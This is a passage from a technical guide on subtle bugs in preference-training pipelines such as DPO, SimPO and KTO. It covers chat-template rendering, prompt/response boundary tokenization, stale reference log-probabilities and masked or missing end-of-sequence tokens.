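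The order of the steps in the code causes another error. If the chosen response begins with an HTML tag and the rejected one with "Sure", the first comparison counts the tag's opening angle bracket as part of the prompt, because a think tag starts with the same character. The code then cuts the chosen response after the bracket. The rejected string differs one character earlier, so the second comparison shortens the prompt to exclude the bracket. The code doesn't go back and restore the bracket to the chosen response, so the model learns to prefer HTML with a missing opening bracket.

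A template that opens the think tag but keeps the reasoning in the last message can lose more text. If only the chosen response contains reasoning, the first comparison assigns its opening think tag to the prompt, and the second removes the tag from the prompt, leaving the chosen response with a closing tag but no opening one. The rejected response is intact in both examples, so the damage does not cancel in any paired loss.

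Sampled responses can also lack the opening tag. When the tag is in the prompt, the model doesn't write it, so a script that saves only the model's output leaves it out. *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, by participants in Open R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, describes this problem in reinforcement learning. The format reward checked only the model's output, which had little chance of matching the required pattern without the opening tag. In one run without learning-rate warmup, the reward for correct answers rose quickly while the format reward stayed at 0. Someone who builds preference pairs from such outputs should restore the tag before rendering them.

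### Qwen3's thinking blocks

Qwen3's template adds and removes thinking blocks depending on a message's position. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes the rule. The template searches backwards for the latest user message that is not a tool result. It removes the reasoning from assistant messages before that message and keeps the reasoning in later ones. If the last assistant message has no reasoning, the template gives it an empty thinking block.

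With ordinary chat data, the response string for "It is blue." therefore starts with an empty block. The effect depends on the loss:

- In DPO, the block cancels as a shared opening, but the model learns its preference only for answers that follow an empty block. With thinking turned on, it will write its answers after real reasoning.
- In SimPO, the block counts toward the length. If it adds four tokens to two responses of five tokens each, the difference between their average log-probabilities falls to 5/9 of its correct value.
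- ORPO's supervised term raises the probability of the empty block, so the model learns to skip its reasoning. A supervised term added to DPO has the same effect, and KTO pushes in the same direction on desirable examples.

Setting the template's `enable_thinking` option to false removes most of these problems for a model that will answer without reasoning. The generation prompt then contains the empty block, so the block falls on the prompt side of the split and the same text precedes the answer in training and in use.

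Because of its rule, the template is not prefix-preserving. Hugging Face demonstrates this with the question "What is 2 * 3?" and a call to a multiplication tool. When the call is the last message, the template adds an empty thinking block before it. Appending the tool's result removes that block.

A pair with one final answer per response doesn't have this problem, because the prompt ends with a user message and renders the same way with or without the answer. Pairs with tool calls may have it. Suppose the chosen response calls the tool, receives 6 and answers, while the rejected response makes the same call and stops. The template adds an empty thinking block to the rejected call, because that call is the last message of its conversation, but not to the chosen call. The first difference between the two strings is then a thinking block that neither response contained, and DPO trains the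 model to avoid it.

The template can also erase an intended difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If a response contains a closing think tag, Qwen3's original template treats everything before it as reasoning and wraps that text in both tags, even if the opening tag was missing. A rejected response whose only fault was the missing opening tag therefore becomes identical to the correct one.

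TRL includes a patched Qwen3 template that checks for both tags before splitting a message and writes a thinking block in every assistant message. According to Hugging Face, TRL automatically swaps in its patched templates for supervised fine-tuning with a loss on assistant messages only, and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, when the model uses tools. Hugging Face does not list DPO, so a DPO user who wants the patched template should set it explicitly.

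For pairs that consist of a conversation and one final answer, the original template is closer than the patched one to what the model will see at inference. The patch puts a thinking block in each of the assistant's earlier replies, including any reasoning that the dataset stores, while the original template removes these blocks at inference.

### Whitespace and unfinished answers

Llama 3's template trims leading and trailing whitespace from each message. An answer that consists of indented code loses the indentation of its first line, which can break a Python program. Two responses that differ only in a trailing line break become identical. The training code can still find the prompt, because the template trims the same messages in both renderings.

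Prompts that end with an unfinished assistant message, such as "The sky is", are harder to render. Datasets use them to give the model the first words of its answer. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* specifies adding the generation prompt if the last message is the user's and continuing the last message if it is the assistant's. Continuing a message means leaving out its end token, so the string stops after "The sky is".

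The 2025 code applied this rule to the prompt but not to the full conversation, where it added the response as a new message. The template therefore closed the message "The sky is" with an end token and put "blue." in a second assistant message. After the code subtracted the prompt, the response began with an end token, so the model learned to stop mid-sentence and start a new message. The unwanted tokens are the same for both responses, so they cancel in DPO, but "blue." still follows the wrong context. Ending the prompt with the user's message and starting both responses with "The sky is" is safer because it keeps the context correct.

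In that version, a prompt whose last message had any other role, such as a tool result, raised an error.

### Default system messages

Qwen2's template adds "You are a helpful assistant." whenever a conversation doesn't start with a system message. Hugging Face quotes a longer default message for Qwen2.5, which also names the model and Alibaba Cloud, and notes that Qwen3 has no default. The default is the same in both renderings of a pair, so it doesn't interfere with the split.

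The default system message can still make training differ from use. A developer may leave it out when writing a ChatML string by hand, or deploy the model with a different system message. An empty system message in the dataset also suppresses the default, because the template only checks the role of the first message. If half the dataset has empty system messages and the other half has none, the model trains on two different contexts without anyone intending it.

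### Datasets that store only full conversations

Many preference datasets store only the full chosen and rejected conversations, so the library has to find the prompt. In the 2025 code, the `extract_prompt` function compared the two conversations from the beginning, took everything before the first difference as the prompt and left the rest as the responses.

If the dataset stores messages, the function compares whole messages. In the sky example, the user's question correctly becomes the prompt and the two assistant messages become the responses. If the dataset stores conversations already rendered as strings, as in the official examples that the forum user mentioned, the function compares characters. The prompt then includes "It is", and the responses begin at " blue." and " green.". This doesn't affect plain DPO, but it shortens the responses that SimPO averages over. The split may also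 fall inside a word, which changes the tokens.

The function can go badly wrong when the two conversations have different system messages. This can happen when a developer uses one system message to request careful answers for the chosen responses and another to request careless answers for the rejected responses, then saves both conversations unchanged.

For stored messages, the first difference is then in the first message, so the extracted prompt is empty. The 2025 code next looks up the prompt's last message, which doesn't exist, so the program should stop with an error. Strings don't cause an error. If the system messages are "Give a careful answer." and "Give a careless answer.", the prompt ends after "Give a care", and the rest of the system message, the user's question and the answer all count as the response.

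The model can then reach a reward accuracy close to 100% just by making "careful" more probable than "careless" at that position, without learning anything about the answers. The log-probabilities of the user's question don't cancel either, because the question follows different text in the two sequences. A corrected mask would remove the system messages from the loss, but the two responses would still answer different prompts, and DPO's derivation requires the same prompt. The developer should use the same system message for both responses, preferably the one that the deployed model will receive.

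Some datasets have a `prompt` column even though the chosen and rejected columns already contain the user's question. The 2025 code detected this only if the formats differed, for example if the prompt was a string and the conversations were lists of messages. If all the columns had the same format, the code treated everything in the chosen column as the response. The question then appeared twice in each sequence, and the second copy counted as part of the response.

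### The doubled beginning-of-sequence token

For many models, every text should begin with a special token. Llama 3's template writes this token into the string, and the Llama 3 tokenizer also adds it by default. A script that renders a conversation as a string and then tokenizes it with default settings therefore produces an input with the token twice.

Hugging Face's guide warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance, but gives no measurement. It suggests either letting the template function return tokens directly or passing `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing the rendered string. Qwen models are not affected because their tokenizer doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token.

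The extra token is in the prompt of both responses, and both the trained model and the reference model receive it. In DPO it adds nothing to the loss, and the curves look normal, but it changes the context. If the inference software uses only one such token, every conversation starts slightly differently from those in training. This is probably a smaller error than a misplaced thinking block, since the rest of the format is intact.

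The problem is more serious if the script tokenizes the prompt and the response separately with default settings. The response then starts with its own beginning-of-sequence token, in the middle of the combined sequence. That token marked the start of a new document during pretraining, so the model may give the prompt less weight when it scores the response.

### Formats that change between training stages

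Developers can easily use one format for supervised fine-tuning, another for preference training and a third at inference, because even models with the same base can use different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both based on Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts each user message between two instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before every message. Either model can process the other's format, but Hugging Face says that it would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

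If preference training uses a format that the starting model doesn't know, the reference model also has to score text in that format. DPO keeps the trained model near the reference model, on the assumption that the reference is good. In an unfamiliar format, the reference may favour bad responses, such as ones that continue the user's message or ignore the question. The penalty for moving away from the reference then discourages the trained model from losing this behaviour, and the problem doesn't show up in the starting loss.

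The learned preference also depends on the format. Each gradient step changes the probability of a response after a particular sequence of tokens. Some of that change will carry over to other formats because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, but the loss doesn't require this. A model can strongly prefer "It is blue." in ChatML but behave much like the reference model in another format.

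Hugging Face's warning is about using a finished model, and it includes no numbers. An experiment on preference training would need to train two models on the same pairs with different templates, then evaluate each model with both templates. The difference between the results with matching and mismatched templates would show how much the mismatch hurts performance.

For a base model, which has had no chat training, TRL's `clone_chat_template` function can copy a template from another model's tokenizer. It also adds any missing special tokens and enlarges the model's embedding table to hold their vectors. If preference training follows immediately, both the model being trained and the reference model start with untrained vectors for the new role markers. Those vectors never change if the run freezes the embeddings and trains only small adapter layers. Supervised fine-tuning in the new format,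 with the new embeddings trainable, should come first.

Some smaller differences appear only in the token ids, so comparing the templates would not reveal them. In hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, the training tool Axolotl and an inference server both produce the text "Ok", a line break and ChatML's start token. Axolotl tokenizes the pieces separately and gets three tokens. The server tokenizes the whole string and gets two, because the tokenizer drops the line break before the start token. In another example, Axolotl and Hugging Face's template write the same Llama 2 conversation, but the token after the beginning token is 518 in one and 29961 in the other, because only one includes a space before the bracket.

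### The same tokens for both models

DPO's log-ratio compares two probabilities of the same text. Suppose instead that the trained model scores a pair in format A while the reference scores come from format B. The measured log-ratio of a response is then

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}(y) = \rho_A(y) + \delta(y), \qquad \delta(y) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_A \mid x_A) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_B \mid x_B)$$

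where $x_A$ and $y_A$ are the prompt and response in format A, $x_B$ and $y_B$ are the same messages in format B, and $\rho_A$ is the correct log-ratio. The error $\delta$ doesn't depend on the trained model, so it stays fixed throughout training. If it is equal for both responses, it cancels in DPO. Usually it isn't. With a response of 500 tokens, an average change of 0.02 per token already adds up to 10.

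The table shows the effect of an error of 10 in either direction at the start of training, when the correct log-ratio difference is 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The weight is the $\sigma$ term that scales DPO's gradient. IPO's target is 5 at this $\beta$, and the last column gives the correct log-ratio difference at which IPO would stop.

| $\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)$ | DPO loss | DPO weight | IPO stops at |
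|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 5 |
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 15 |
| +10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | −5 |

In DPO, the gradient for each pair still points in the right direction, but the error changes the pair's weight for reasons unrelated to the preference. IPO is more vulnerable because, with an error of +10, it trains the model to make the rejected response more probable relative to the chosen one until the difference reaches −5.

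In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ can cancel a positive error that all examples share, under the same conditions as with an unmasked prompt. It cannot cancel a negative one, because the estimate of $z_0$ never falls below zero. Neither error affects SimPO or ORPO, because they don't use a reference model.

This mistake is unlikely within one ordinary run. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, Hugging Face's DPO trainer uses the starting model as the reference, and the reference and the model being trained score the same batch. The mistake is more likely when a script stores the reference model's log-probabilities. Since the reference model doesn't change, the script can compute them once and then remove the model from memory. TRL offers this as `precompute_ref_log_probs`, which processes the entire training dataset before training starts. TRL doesn't allow this option together with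 `sync_ref_model`, which updates the reference model during training and would make the stored values wrong.

The stored reference scores are also wrong if the template changes. If a team saves them with its dataset and later renders the messages again for another run, it may pair new tokens with old scores. The program keeps running because the arrays still have the right shape, with one number per response.

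Templates change surprisingly often. DeepSeek added the opening think tag to R1's generation prompt after releasing the model, and users found that their software no longer recognised the reasoning (kebeliu, *Adding ‹think›\n after chat template will cause vllm to not return reasoning_content*). Llama 3.2's template writes the current date into the system message, so the same conversation gives different tokens on different days. Switching Qwen3's thinking option or adopting one of TRL's patched templates also changes the rendered string. To avoid using stale log-probabilities, a team can save the token ids with them and recompute whenever the ids differ.

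## Where the prompt ends and the response begins

The chat template produces a string, but the loss mask needs a position in a list of tokens. Encoding the prompt and the response together can give different tokens from encoding them separately, so the code has to choose which encoding to train on and which token is the first to count toward the loss.

### How one space changes the tokens

Hugging Face tested TRL's DPO trainer in 2025 with a shortened version of the sky example. The test file uses the GPT-2 ids 464, 6766 and 318 for "The sky is", 4171 for " blue" and 4077 for " green". Because each response starts with its own space, encoding "The sky is blue" in one piece gives 464, 6766, 318, 4171, the same as the prompt's ids followed by the response's.

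If the space is at the end of the prompt instead, encoding "The sky is " gives 464, 6766, 318, 220, where 220 is a single space. Encoding the full sentence still gives 464, 6766, 318, 4171. The 220 is gone because the tokenizer merged the space at the end of the prompt with the first word of the response into one token, 4171. This is called a boundary merge.

Whether a merge happens also depends on the response. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article about training models to use tools, prints the ids that Qwen2.5's tokenizer produces for "What's 2+2?". The space before the first 2 is a separate token, so this tokenizer doesn't attach a space to a digit. If a prompt ends in a space, that space merges with the response "four" but not with "4".

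Llama 2's tokenizer, which TinyLlama also uses, causes a related problem because it adds a space to the start of any text it encodes. The answer "The sun." starts with token 450 (" The") when the code encodes it alone, but with token 1576 ("The") when it follows a line break in a full conversation. The first response token changes even though nothing has merged.

### Encoding the parts separately

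The simplest procedure is to encode the prompt and each response separately and join the token lists. The original DPO repository does this, as TRL's DPO trainer did in 2025. The lengths of the lists give the position of the boundary, so the mask is always in the right place. Both responses also follow the same prompt tokens, which are the ones the model will receive at inference.

The problem occurs at the start of the response. If the prompt ends in a space, the model trains on a space token followed by "blue" without a leading space. That sequence is rare in pretraining data, where the tokenizer nearly always merged a space and the word after it into one token. The model will probably give both "blue" and "green" a low probability there, so DPO compares two unlikely continuations. With Llama 2's tokenizer, the model trains on " The" with a leading space after the line break that opens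 the answer, although at inference it would normally generate "The" without one.

Separate encoding does more damage when the code finds the prompt by comparing characters, as TRL did in 2025 for datasets that store only full strings. "The sky is blue." and "The sky is black." both start with "The sky is bl", so the two responses become "ue." and "ack.". Training then makes "ue" more likely relative to "ack" after " bl". But a model with " blue" and " black" in its vocabulary usually generates each word as one token and rarely produces " bl" separately, so this training may have little effect on its answers.

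Hugging Face's test could not reveal any of these problems. It replaces the tokenizer with a stand-in that has entries for only three strings, "The sky is", " blue" and " green", so there is no encoding of the full sentence to compare with.

### Encoding the whole and cutting it

The alternative is joint encoding, which encodes the prompt and response as one string and then cuts the token list in two. ByteDance's training library VeOmni does this for pairs of plain strings. The response then has its usual tokens, but the code must find where to cut the list.

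One way to find the boundary is to encode the prompt alone, count its tokens and split the full token list at that number. In 2025, Hugging Face used this method in a TRL function that assembles batches of chat data. The method fails when the end of the prompt and the start of the response merge into one token. "The sky is " has four tokens, but the fourth token of the full sentence is " blue", so the mask assigns " blue" to the prompt. Only the full stop and the EOS token remain in the loss, as with the misaligned mask described earlier.

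Older versions of TRL had a correction for this in a function called `build_tokenized_answer`. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, has a version of the function in its own training library, with these steps:

1. Encode the prompt and response as one string.
2. Encode the prompt alone and count its tokens. Call the number $n$.
3. Compare the prompt's tokens with the first $n$ tokens of the full list.
4. If they are equal, cut after token $n$. If they differ, cut after token $n-1$.

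For "The sky is ", the fourth tokens differ (220 and 4171), so the function moves the cut back by one and the response correctly starts at " blue".

The comparison in step 3 is reliable because if the first $n$ tokens match, they spell the prompt and nothing else. The correction in step 4 is less reliable because it always moves the cut by one token. Suppose a prompt ends mid-word with " wher", which takes two tokens, and the response begins with "eas". In the full string, " whereas" may be a single token. Moving back by one token then puts the cut after " whereas", so the loss excludes the whole word. The function also checks that two lengths agree, but this check can fail only if the prompt alone has more tokens than the prompt and response together.

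Cerebras has an unusual way of finding where the prompt ends in the rendered string. The code puts a marker, the word "response" in angle brackets, before each response, renders the conversation, searches for the last marker and deletes it. This avoids rendering the prompt separately. With Qwen3's template, the marker would come after the empty thinking block, so the block would count as part of the prompt. The method fails if the chosen response itself contains the marker, which is possible in data with XML-style tags. The code then treats everything before that tag as prompt and cuts the rejected string at the same character position.

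### Keeping the ids from generation

A model samples a response as token ids, which software then turns into text. A script that saves those ids along with the prompt's ids doesn't need to search for the boundary. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer in TRL (*grpo_trainer.py*) requires any user-supplied generation function to return the prompt ids, the response ids and the log-probabilities.

This works only for responses sampled with the same tokenizer. Responses written by people or by a model from another family have no usable token IDs, so the code has to encode their text.

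For the prompt "The sky is " and the response "blue.", the procedures give these results:

| Procedure | Tokens on the prompt side | First token in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | "The", " sky", " is", " " | "blue" |
| Joint encoding, cut at the prompt's length | "The", " sky", " is", " blue" | "." |
| Joint encoding, cut moved back after a merge | "The", " sky", " is" | " blue" |
| Ids kept from generation | "The", " sky", " is", " " | whichever token the model produced |

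The early version of HALOs, which draws on the DPO repository, most likely encodes the parts separately too, but the later version may differ. Hugging Face doesn't document how the current DPO trainer in TRL finds the boundary. Running the pair in the table through the installed version with GPT-2's tokenizer would show which method it uses. If token 220 appears at the join, the trainer encodes the parts separately. If token 4171 appears, it encodes them together, and the mask shows whether it corrects the cut.

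### What a misplaced boundary does to the loss

A mask that starts one token early is harmless in DPO as long as both responses share the extra prompt token. In SimPO, it adds a token to each average. The responses " blue." and " green." have three tokens each, including EOS, and their average log-probabilities differ by 1.30. Counting " is" as well reduces the difference to 0.98, whatever probability the model gives that token. For responses of 300 tokens, the same mistake would reduce the difference by only about 0.3%.

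A mask that starts one token late matters most when the answer is a single word, a number or a multiple-choice letter, because the first token may be the only one that differs between the responses.

A merge is worse when it happens with only one of the two responses. For example, suppose the prompt is "Two plus two is ", with a space at the end, the chosen response is "4." and the rejected response is "five.". In joint encoding, Qwen2.5's tokenizer keeps the space separate before "4" but merges it into " five". If the code cuts both token lists at the prompt's length, " five" ends up on the prompt side. The loss then includes "4" but not " five", so DPO no longer directly lowers the probability of " five".

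Moving the cut back brings " five" into the loss again, but the two prompts now differ, which DPO's derivation doesn't allow. The chosen response follows a space token, while the rejected response follows " is". Cerebras logs a warning if the two prompts differ by more than one token. Here they differ by exactly one, so training continues without a warning.

Moving the space to the responses solves the problem. The prompt is then "Two plus two is" in both sequences, and the responses are " 4." and " five.". The space before "4" belongs in the response because the model now has to produce it. If the model gives the space token a probability of 0.30 and "4" after it 0.95, the two tokens contribute −1.26 to the chosen log-probability. With the space in the prompt, the contribution was only −0.05, so raising the probability of "4" could increase the chosen log-probability only slightly.

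Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) followed this practice in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. Their prompt ends with "TL;DR:" and no space, and they add a space to the start of every summary. They explain that a trailing space in the prompt can cause odd generations because of how tokenization works, but they don't report a comparison with prompts that end in a space.

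Code that encodes the prompt and response separately needs an adjustment for Llama 2's tokenizer if the response starts with a space. The tokenizer adds a space itself, so the response gets an extra space token.

### Why chat templates usually prevent merges

A tokenizer first splits the text at special tokens and then applies its merges within each piece, so a merge can't cross a special token. If a special token came directly before the response, no token could contain text from both the prompt and the response.

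In most chat formats, the generation prompt ends in ordinary text. In Qwen2.5's ChatML, the last three tokens before the response are the start token (151644), "assistant" (77091) and a line break (198). The line break usually separates the prompt from the response just as well, because the tokenizer doesn't join it to a following letter or digit. In Hugging Face's example, the answer "4." has the ids 19 and 13 both in a full conversation and when the model generates it.

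A line break can still merge with other characters. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has an entry for two line breaks together, so if a response starts with a line break, it merges with the one that ends the generation prompt. The tokenizer can also merge a line break with the punctuation before it. In the token ids that Hugging Face prints, a closing angle bracket is 29 by itself, but a closing angle bracket followed by a line break is the single token 397.

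Merges are more likely when a format has no special tokens at the boundary. TinyLlama's chat template writes its role markers as ordinary text, and the tokenizer splits the assistant marker into six tokens. Llama 2's instruction markers are also ordinary text, with only a space between the closing marker and the answer, so it again matters whether the space goes in the prompt or the response. Plain-text datasets and prompts that end with an unfinished assistant message have no marker at the boundary.

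Neither Hugging Face nor Huang and colleagues report how often merges occur in real preference data or how much they reduce a trained model's performance. The rate probably depends far more on the format than on the content. With GPT-2's tokenizer and prompts that end in a space, almost every response that starts with an ordinary word will merge, whereas almost none will in ChatML. The comparison in step 3 of `build_tokenized_answer` is enough to count the merges in a particular dataset.

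A library can avoid searching for the boundary by building the mask while it encodes the messages. In torchtune, a PyTorch library for fine-tuning, one function call returns both the tokens and the mask for each response.

### Responses sampled from the model

Many preference datasets contain responses sampled from the model that will be trained on them. Saving only the text of these responses loses information, because different token lists can produce the same text. In Hugging Face's example, "hello" can be one token or "he" followed by "llo". A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical encoding, but a model generates tokens one at a time and sometimes produces a different split. Decoding the model's tokens to text and encoding that text again replaces them with the canonical ones.

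Hugging Face describes the problem in reinforcement learning with tools, where the obvious training loop decodes each output, looks for a tool call, runs it, adds the result to a list of messages and encodes the whole conversation again. The gradient then sometimes applies to tokens that the model never sampled. The loss occasionally spikes, and eventually the program may stop with an error about mismatched array shapes. The loop also keeps no record of which tokens the model wrote. *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, from the documentation of the reinforcement learning library verl, likewise explains that once the code has encoded the full conversation, the flat token list no longer shows which tokens belong to which message.

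The solution is to keep the sampled ids in one growing list and never encode them again. LMSYS (2026) calls this token-in, token-out and uses it in Miles, its reinforcement learning framework. The program still decodes the output to find tool calls, but then discards the text. Only the tool's result and its markers need encoding. To get their tokens, the code renders a dummy conversation with and without the tool message and takes the difference. For the result "4" in Qwen2.5's format, the difference is 18 tokens.

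The subtraction works only if the template is prefix-preserving, meaning that adding a tool message leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face checked 19 model families, and all except Qwen3 met this condition without modification. Hugging Face includes a function in TRL that checks templates for this property, for use in its own tool-calling code.

The short code example in Hugging Face's article has a small boundary error. Qwen2.5's template writes a line break after each end token, but the model stops generating at the end token. The dummy conversation rendered without the tool message includes the line break after its last end token, so the subtraction removes that line break. The combined list then has no line break between the model's message and the tool result. Cutting the shorter rendering right after its last end token before subtracting would restore the line break.

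Preference training with DPO is less sensitive to re-encoding than PPO is. PPO compares the current probability of each sampled token with a stored one, and that comparison is invalid if the tokens have changed. DPO scores each response afresh with both models, and its formula works for any token list. For the same reason, re-encoding won't cause a shape error in DPO, so the change can go unnoticed. The main drawback is that the update applies to the canonical tokens, which may differ from the ones the model generated. If the model tends to write "hello" as "he" and "llo", lowering the probability of the single token "hello" doesn't directly discourage the two-token version.

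The error is larger if a script reuses log-probabilities from generation. The starting model often both samples the responses and serves as the reference model, so a script may use its stored log-probabilities as reference scores to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the model sampled "he" and "llo" with a combined probability of 0.0001, while the single token "hello" has a probability of 0.02. If the code re-encodes the text as "hello" but keeps the old score, the log-ratio is 5.3 too high before training starts. Like a stale reference score after a template change, this error lasts for the whole run, and it usually affects only one response of the pair.

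Tool calls can change even more, because datasets often store them as structured data instead of text. The template then converts them back to text, possibly with different spacing, a different argument order, or "False" instead of "false". If the rejected call was worse only because of its formatting, this conversion may remove the difference between the responses.

Anyone who samples responses for a preference dataset should therefore save the token ids along with the text. Servers that follow OpenAI's interface traditionally returned only text, but vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a `return_token_ids` option that returns both. If an agent summarises or deletes parts of its earlier conversation, the saved prompt should contain the tokens that the model received after the last such edit. For reinforcement learning, Hugging Face likewise recommends treating everything up to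 that edit as prompt and giving it zeros in the mask.

Saved ids can create a new difference in tokenization when the two responses come from different sources. Often, a stronger model writes the chosen response and the model being trained writes the rejected one. If the script encodes the chosen text but keeps the sampled ids of the rejected response, unusual splits of a word, such as "he" and "llo" for "hello", appear only in the rejected response. DPO can then lower its loss by making those splits less probable, which has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. It is safer to encode both responses from text in such a dataset.

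## End-of-sequence tokens: missing, doubled or masked

Generation stops only when the model produces an EOS token, so the model has to learn to predict that token as it does any other. Several common settings keep the EOS token out of the loss, add a second one, or replace it with something the generation software doesn't recognise.

### Why the EOS token belongs to the response

Without an EOS token, the response log-probability measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with the response text, whether or not it stops there. In the running example, the model gives " blue" a probability of 0.50 and the full stop after it 0.50. The product, 0.25, is the total probability of all answers that begin with " blue.", including " blue. At night it is black." The finished answer " blue." also includes the EOS token, which has a probability of 0.80, so its probability is 0.20.

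DPO's derivation treats the model as a probability distribution over responses. Finished answers form such a distribution, because their probabilities add up to 1 if the model always stops eventually. Openings overlap, so each answer counts once for every opening it contains, and the probabilities add up to the average answer length in tokens instead of 1. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) also treat the EOS token as necessary for a sound distribution. Their method, QRPO, fits the log-ratio of each individual response to a target computed from its reward. An appendix lists the EOS errors they encountered in fine-tuning libraries.

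The EOS token matters most when one response is the beginning of the other. Suppose the chosen response is "It is blue." and the rejected one repeats that sentence three times. Without EOS tokens, both responses start with the entire chosen response, so its log-probabilities cancel in the DPO loss. The loss then only lowers the probability of the repetition. With EOS tokens, it also raises the probability of stopping after the first sentence, which the annotator preferred.

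### What DPO does to the probability of stopping

Let $s$ be the text tokens of a response $y$, without the EOS token. The EOS token adds its own log-ratio $e(s)$ to the sum:

$$e(s) = \log \pi_\theta(\mathrm{EOS} \mid x, s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{EOS} \mid x, s)$$

The difference that DPO multiplies by $\beta$ then has two parts, one for the text and one for the endings:

$$\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = [\rho(s_w) - \rho(s_l)] + [e(s_w) - e(s_l)]$$

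A gradient step raises $e(s_w)$ and lowers $e(s_l)$, so the model becomes more likely to stop after the chosen response and less likely to stop after the rejected one. The size of the push on the EOS token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is $\beta w (1-p)$, where $w$ is the $\sigma$ weight from the DPO gradient and $p$ is the current probability of EOS. In the example, $p$ is 0.80 after both responses, so the pushes are +0.0096 and −0.0096.

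During training, the push after the chosen response shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, while the push after the rejected response grows as $p$ falls. For the same weight, the push after the rejected response is 4.5 times as large at $p = 0.10$ as at $p = 0.80$.

Both pushes act on the same parameters, often in similar contexts, so they partly cancel. DPO therefore teaches the model to stop after one answer rather than another, but not to stop in general. Its loss also stays the same if EOS becomes less likely by the same factor after both answers. For example, if the probability of EOS fell from 0.80 to 0.40 after both " blue." and " green.", each $e$ would be −0.69 and the loss would stay at 0.648, although the model would now run on in most of its answers. A fall after both answers is plausible because Huang and colleagues saw the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses generally decrease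 together during DPO, though they did not break the decrease down by token.

Changes in the probability of EOS can also lower the loss without any change in the text. If that probability rose to 0.90 after " blue." and fell to 0.40 after " green.", the two changes would add 0.81 to a log-ratio difference of 0.92, lowering the loss from 0.648 to 0.611.

A model has to learn to stop mainly during the supervised stage, where every example raises the probability of EOS. If that stage worked, DPO can probably do without the token. Saini and colleagues' frequent-token mask covered the ending token without lowering the win rate, but they started from instruction-tuned models that had already been trained to stop.

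ORPO is often run without a separate supervised stage first, so an EOS error also affects its supervised term. In KTO, a general fall in the probability of stopping changes the loss because $z_0$ can't offset it. Training on desirable examples then raises the probability again, while training on undesirable ones lowers it further.

SimPO is sensitive to the number of ending tokens even if they have the same probabilities in both responses. The table shows the running pair, with that assumption:

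| Ending of both responses | Tokens counted | DPO: log-ratio difference | SimPO: difference of average log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| one EOS token | 3 | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| EOS missing or masked | 2 | 0.92 | 1.96 |
| two EOS tokens | 4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| marker split into seven ordinary tokens | 9 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

For responses of several hundred tokens, the changes in the last column would be small.

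### Data without an EOS token

A missing EOS token can affect both stages, but it does the most harm in the supervised one. In the TRL issue *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn describes supervised models that sometimes never learned to stop, because the trainer did not necessarily add an EOS token to the end of each example in a plain-text dataset.

The EOS ids after the text in the printed batch were misleading because they were only padding. The attention mask, which marks real tokens with a one and padding with a zero, had a zero at each of those positions. vwxyzjn proposed a template that adds an EOS token after the last message. In the new batch, the first EOS token had a one in the attention mask, and the padding came after it.

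A custom tokenizer can cause the same problem. In the forum thread *How to add EOS when training T5?*, a user's trained model kept generating until it reached the token limit. The official T5 tokenizer adds the EOS token in a final step called a post-processor, which the user's own tokenizer lacked.

The damage is worse if the supervised trainer packs examples, joining them into long sequences to avoid padding. Without an EOS token between two examples, the next prompt comes directly after an answer, so the model learns to continue with a new question where it should have stopped.

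In DPO, omitting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token from both responses removes $e(s_w) - e(s_l)$ from the loss. Training then no longer acts directly on the probability of stopping, but training on other tokens can still change it through the shared parameters. TRL's developers guarded against this omission in 2025. In their test file, *test dpo trainer*, the expected ids for " blue" are 4171 and 2, where 2 is the EOS token.

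### Padding with the EOS token

TRL still pads with the EOS token by default when a tokenizer has no padding token. Whether this causes an error depends on how the code builds the loss mask. A length-based mask uses positions. The code knows how many real tokens a sequence has and puts zeros after the last one. An id-based mask puts a zero wherever the token id equals the padding id, so it also removes the real EOS token. For the end of the chosen sequence in the running example, the masks are:

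| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | " blue" | "." | EOS | EOS as padding | EOS as padding |
| Length-based mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Id-based mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the id-based mask, no example in supervised training teaches the model to stop. In DPO, the mask removes the end-of-sequence terms for both the chosen and rejected responses, as if the tokens were missing.

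The attention mask can have the same fault, and correcting only the loss mask doesn't fix it. If the code builds the attention mask by comparing each token id with the padding id, and the end-of-turn token also serves as EOS and padding, the mask hides every end-of-turn token in the conversation. Both the trained model and the reference model then process earlier messages without their closing markers, although the deployed model will receive those markers.

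In 2024, Huang and colleagues advised against using the same token for EOS and padding. In their work on Reddit summaries, they appended an EOS token to each summary and padded with a separate token. They explained that if the two shared a token, the supervised stage would mask EOS as padding, and the trained model would often continue without stopping.

They also report that their final models always learned to end summaries with the EOS token, but their evidence for this is thin. They cite Figure 8, which plots the training curves of DPO models and doesn't show how the summaries end. A more relevant table gives sample summaries for one post, in which the supervised and PPO summaries end with an EOS token but the DPO summary shows none. They did not train a second set of models with a shared token for comparison.

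Matrenok and colleagues found that TRL's supervised trainer masked the EOS token in the loss when it was also the padding token, as it was in TRL's own examples. The resulting models never predicted EOS, so they generated text without stopping. According to the paper, two code changes, numbers 3200 and 3328 on TRL's tracker, fixed the bug. In older documentation, Hugging Face had warned users to give the two tokens different ids, because otherwise the model might not predict EOS properly.

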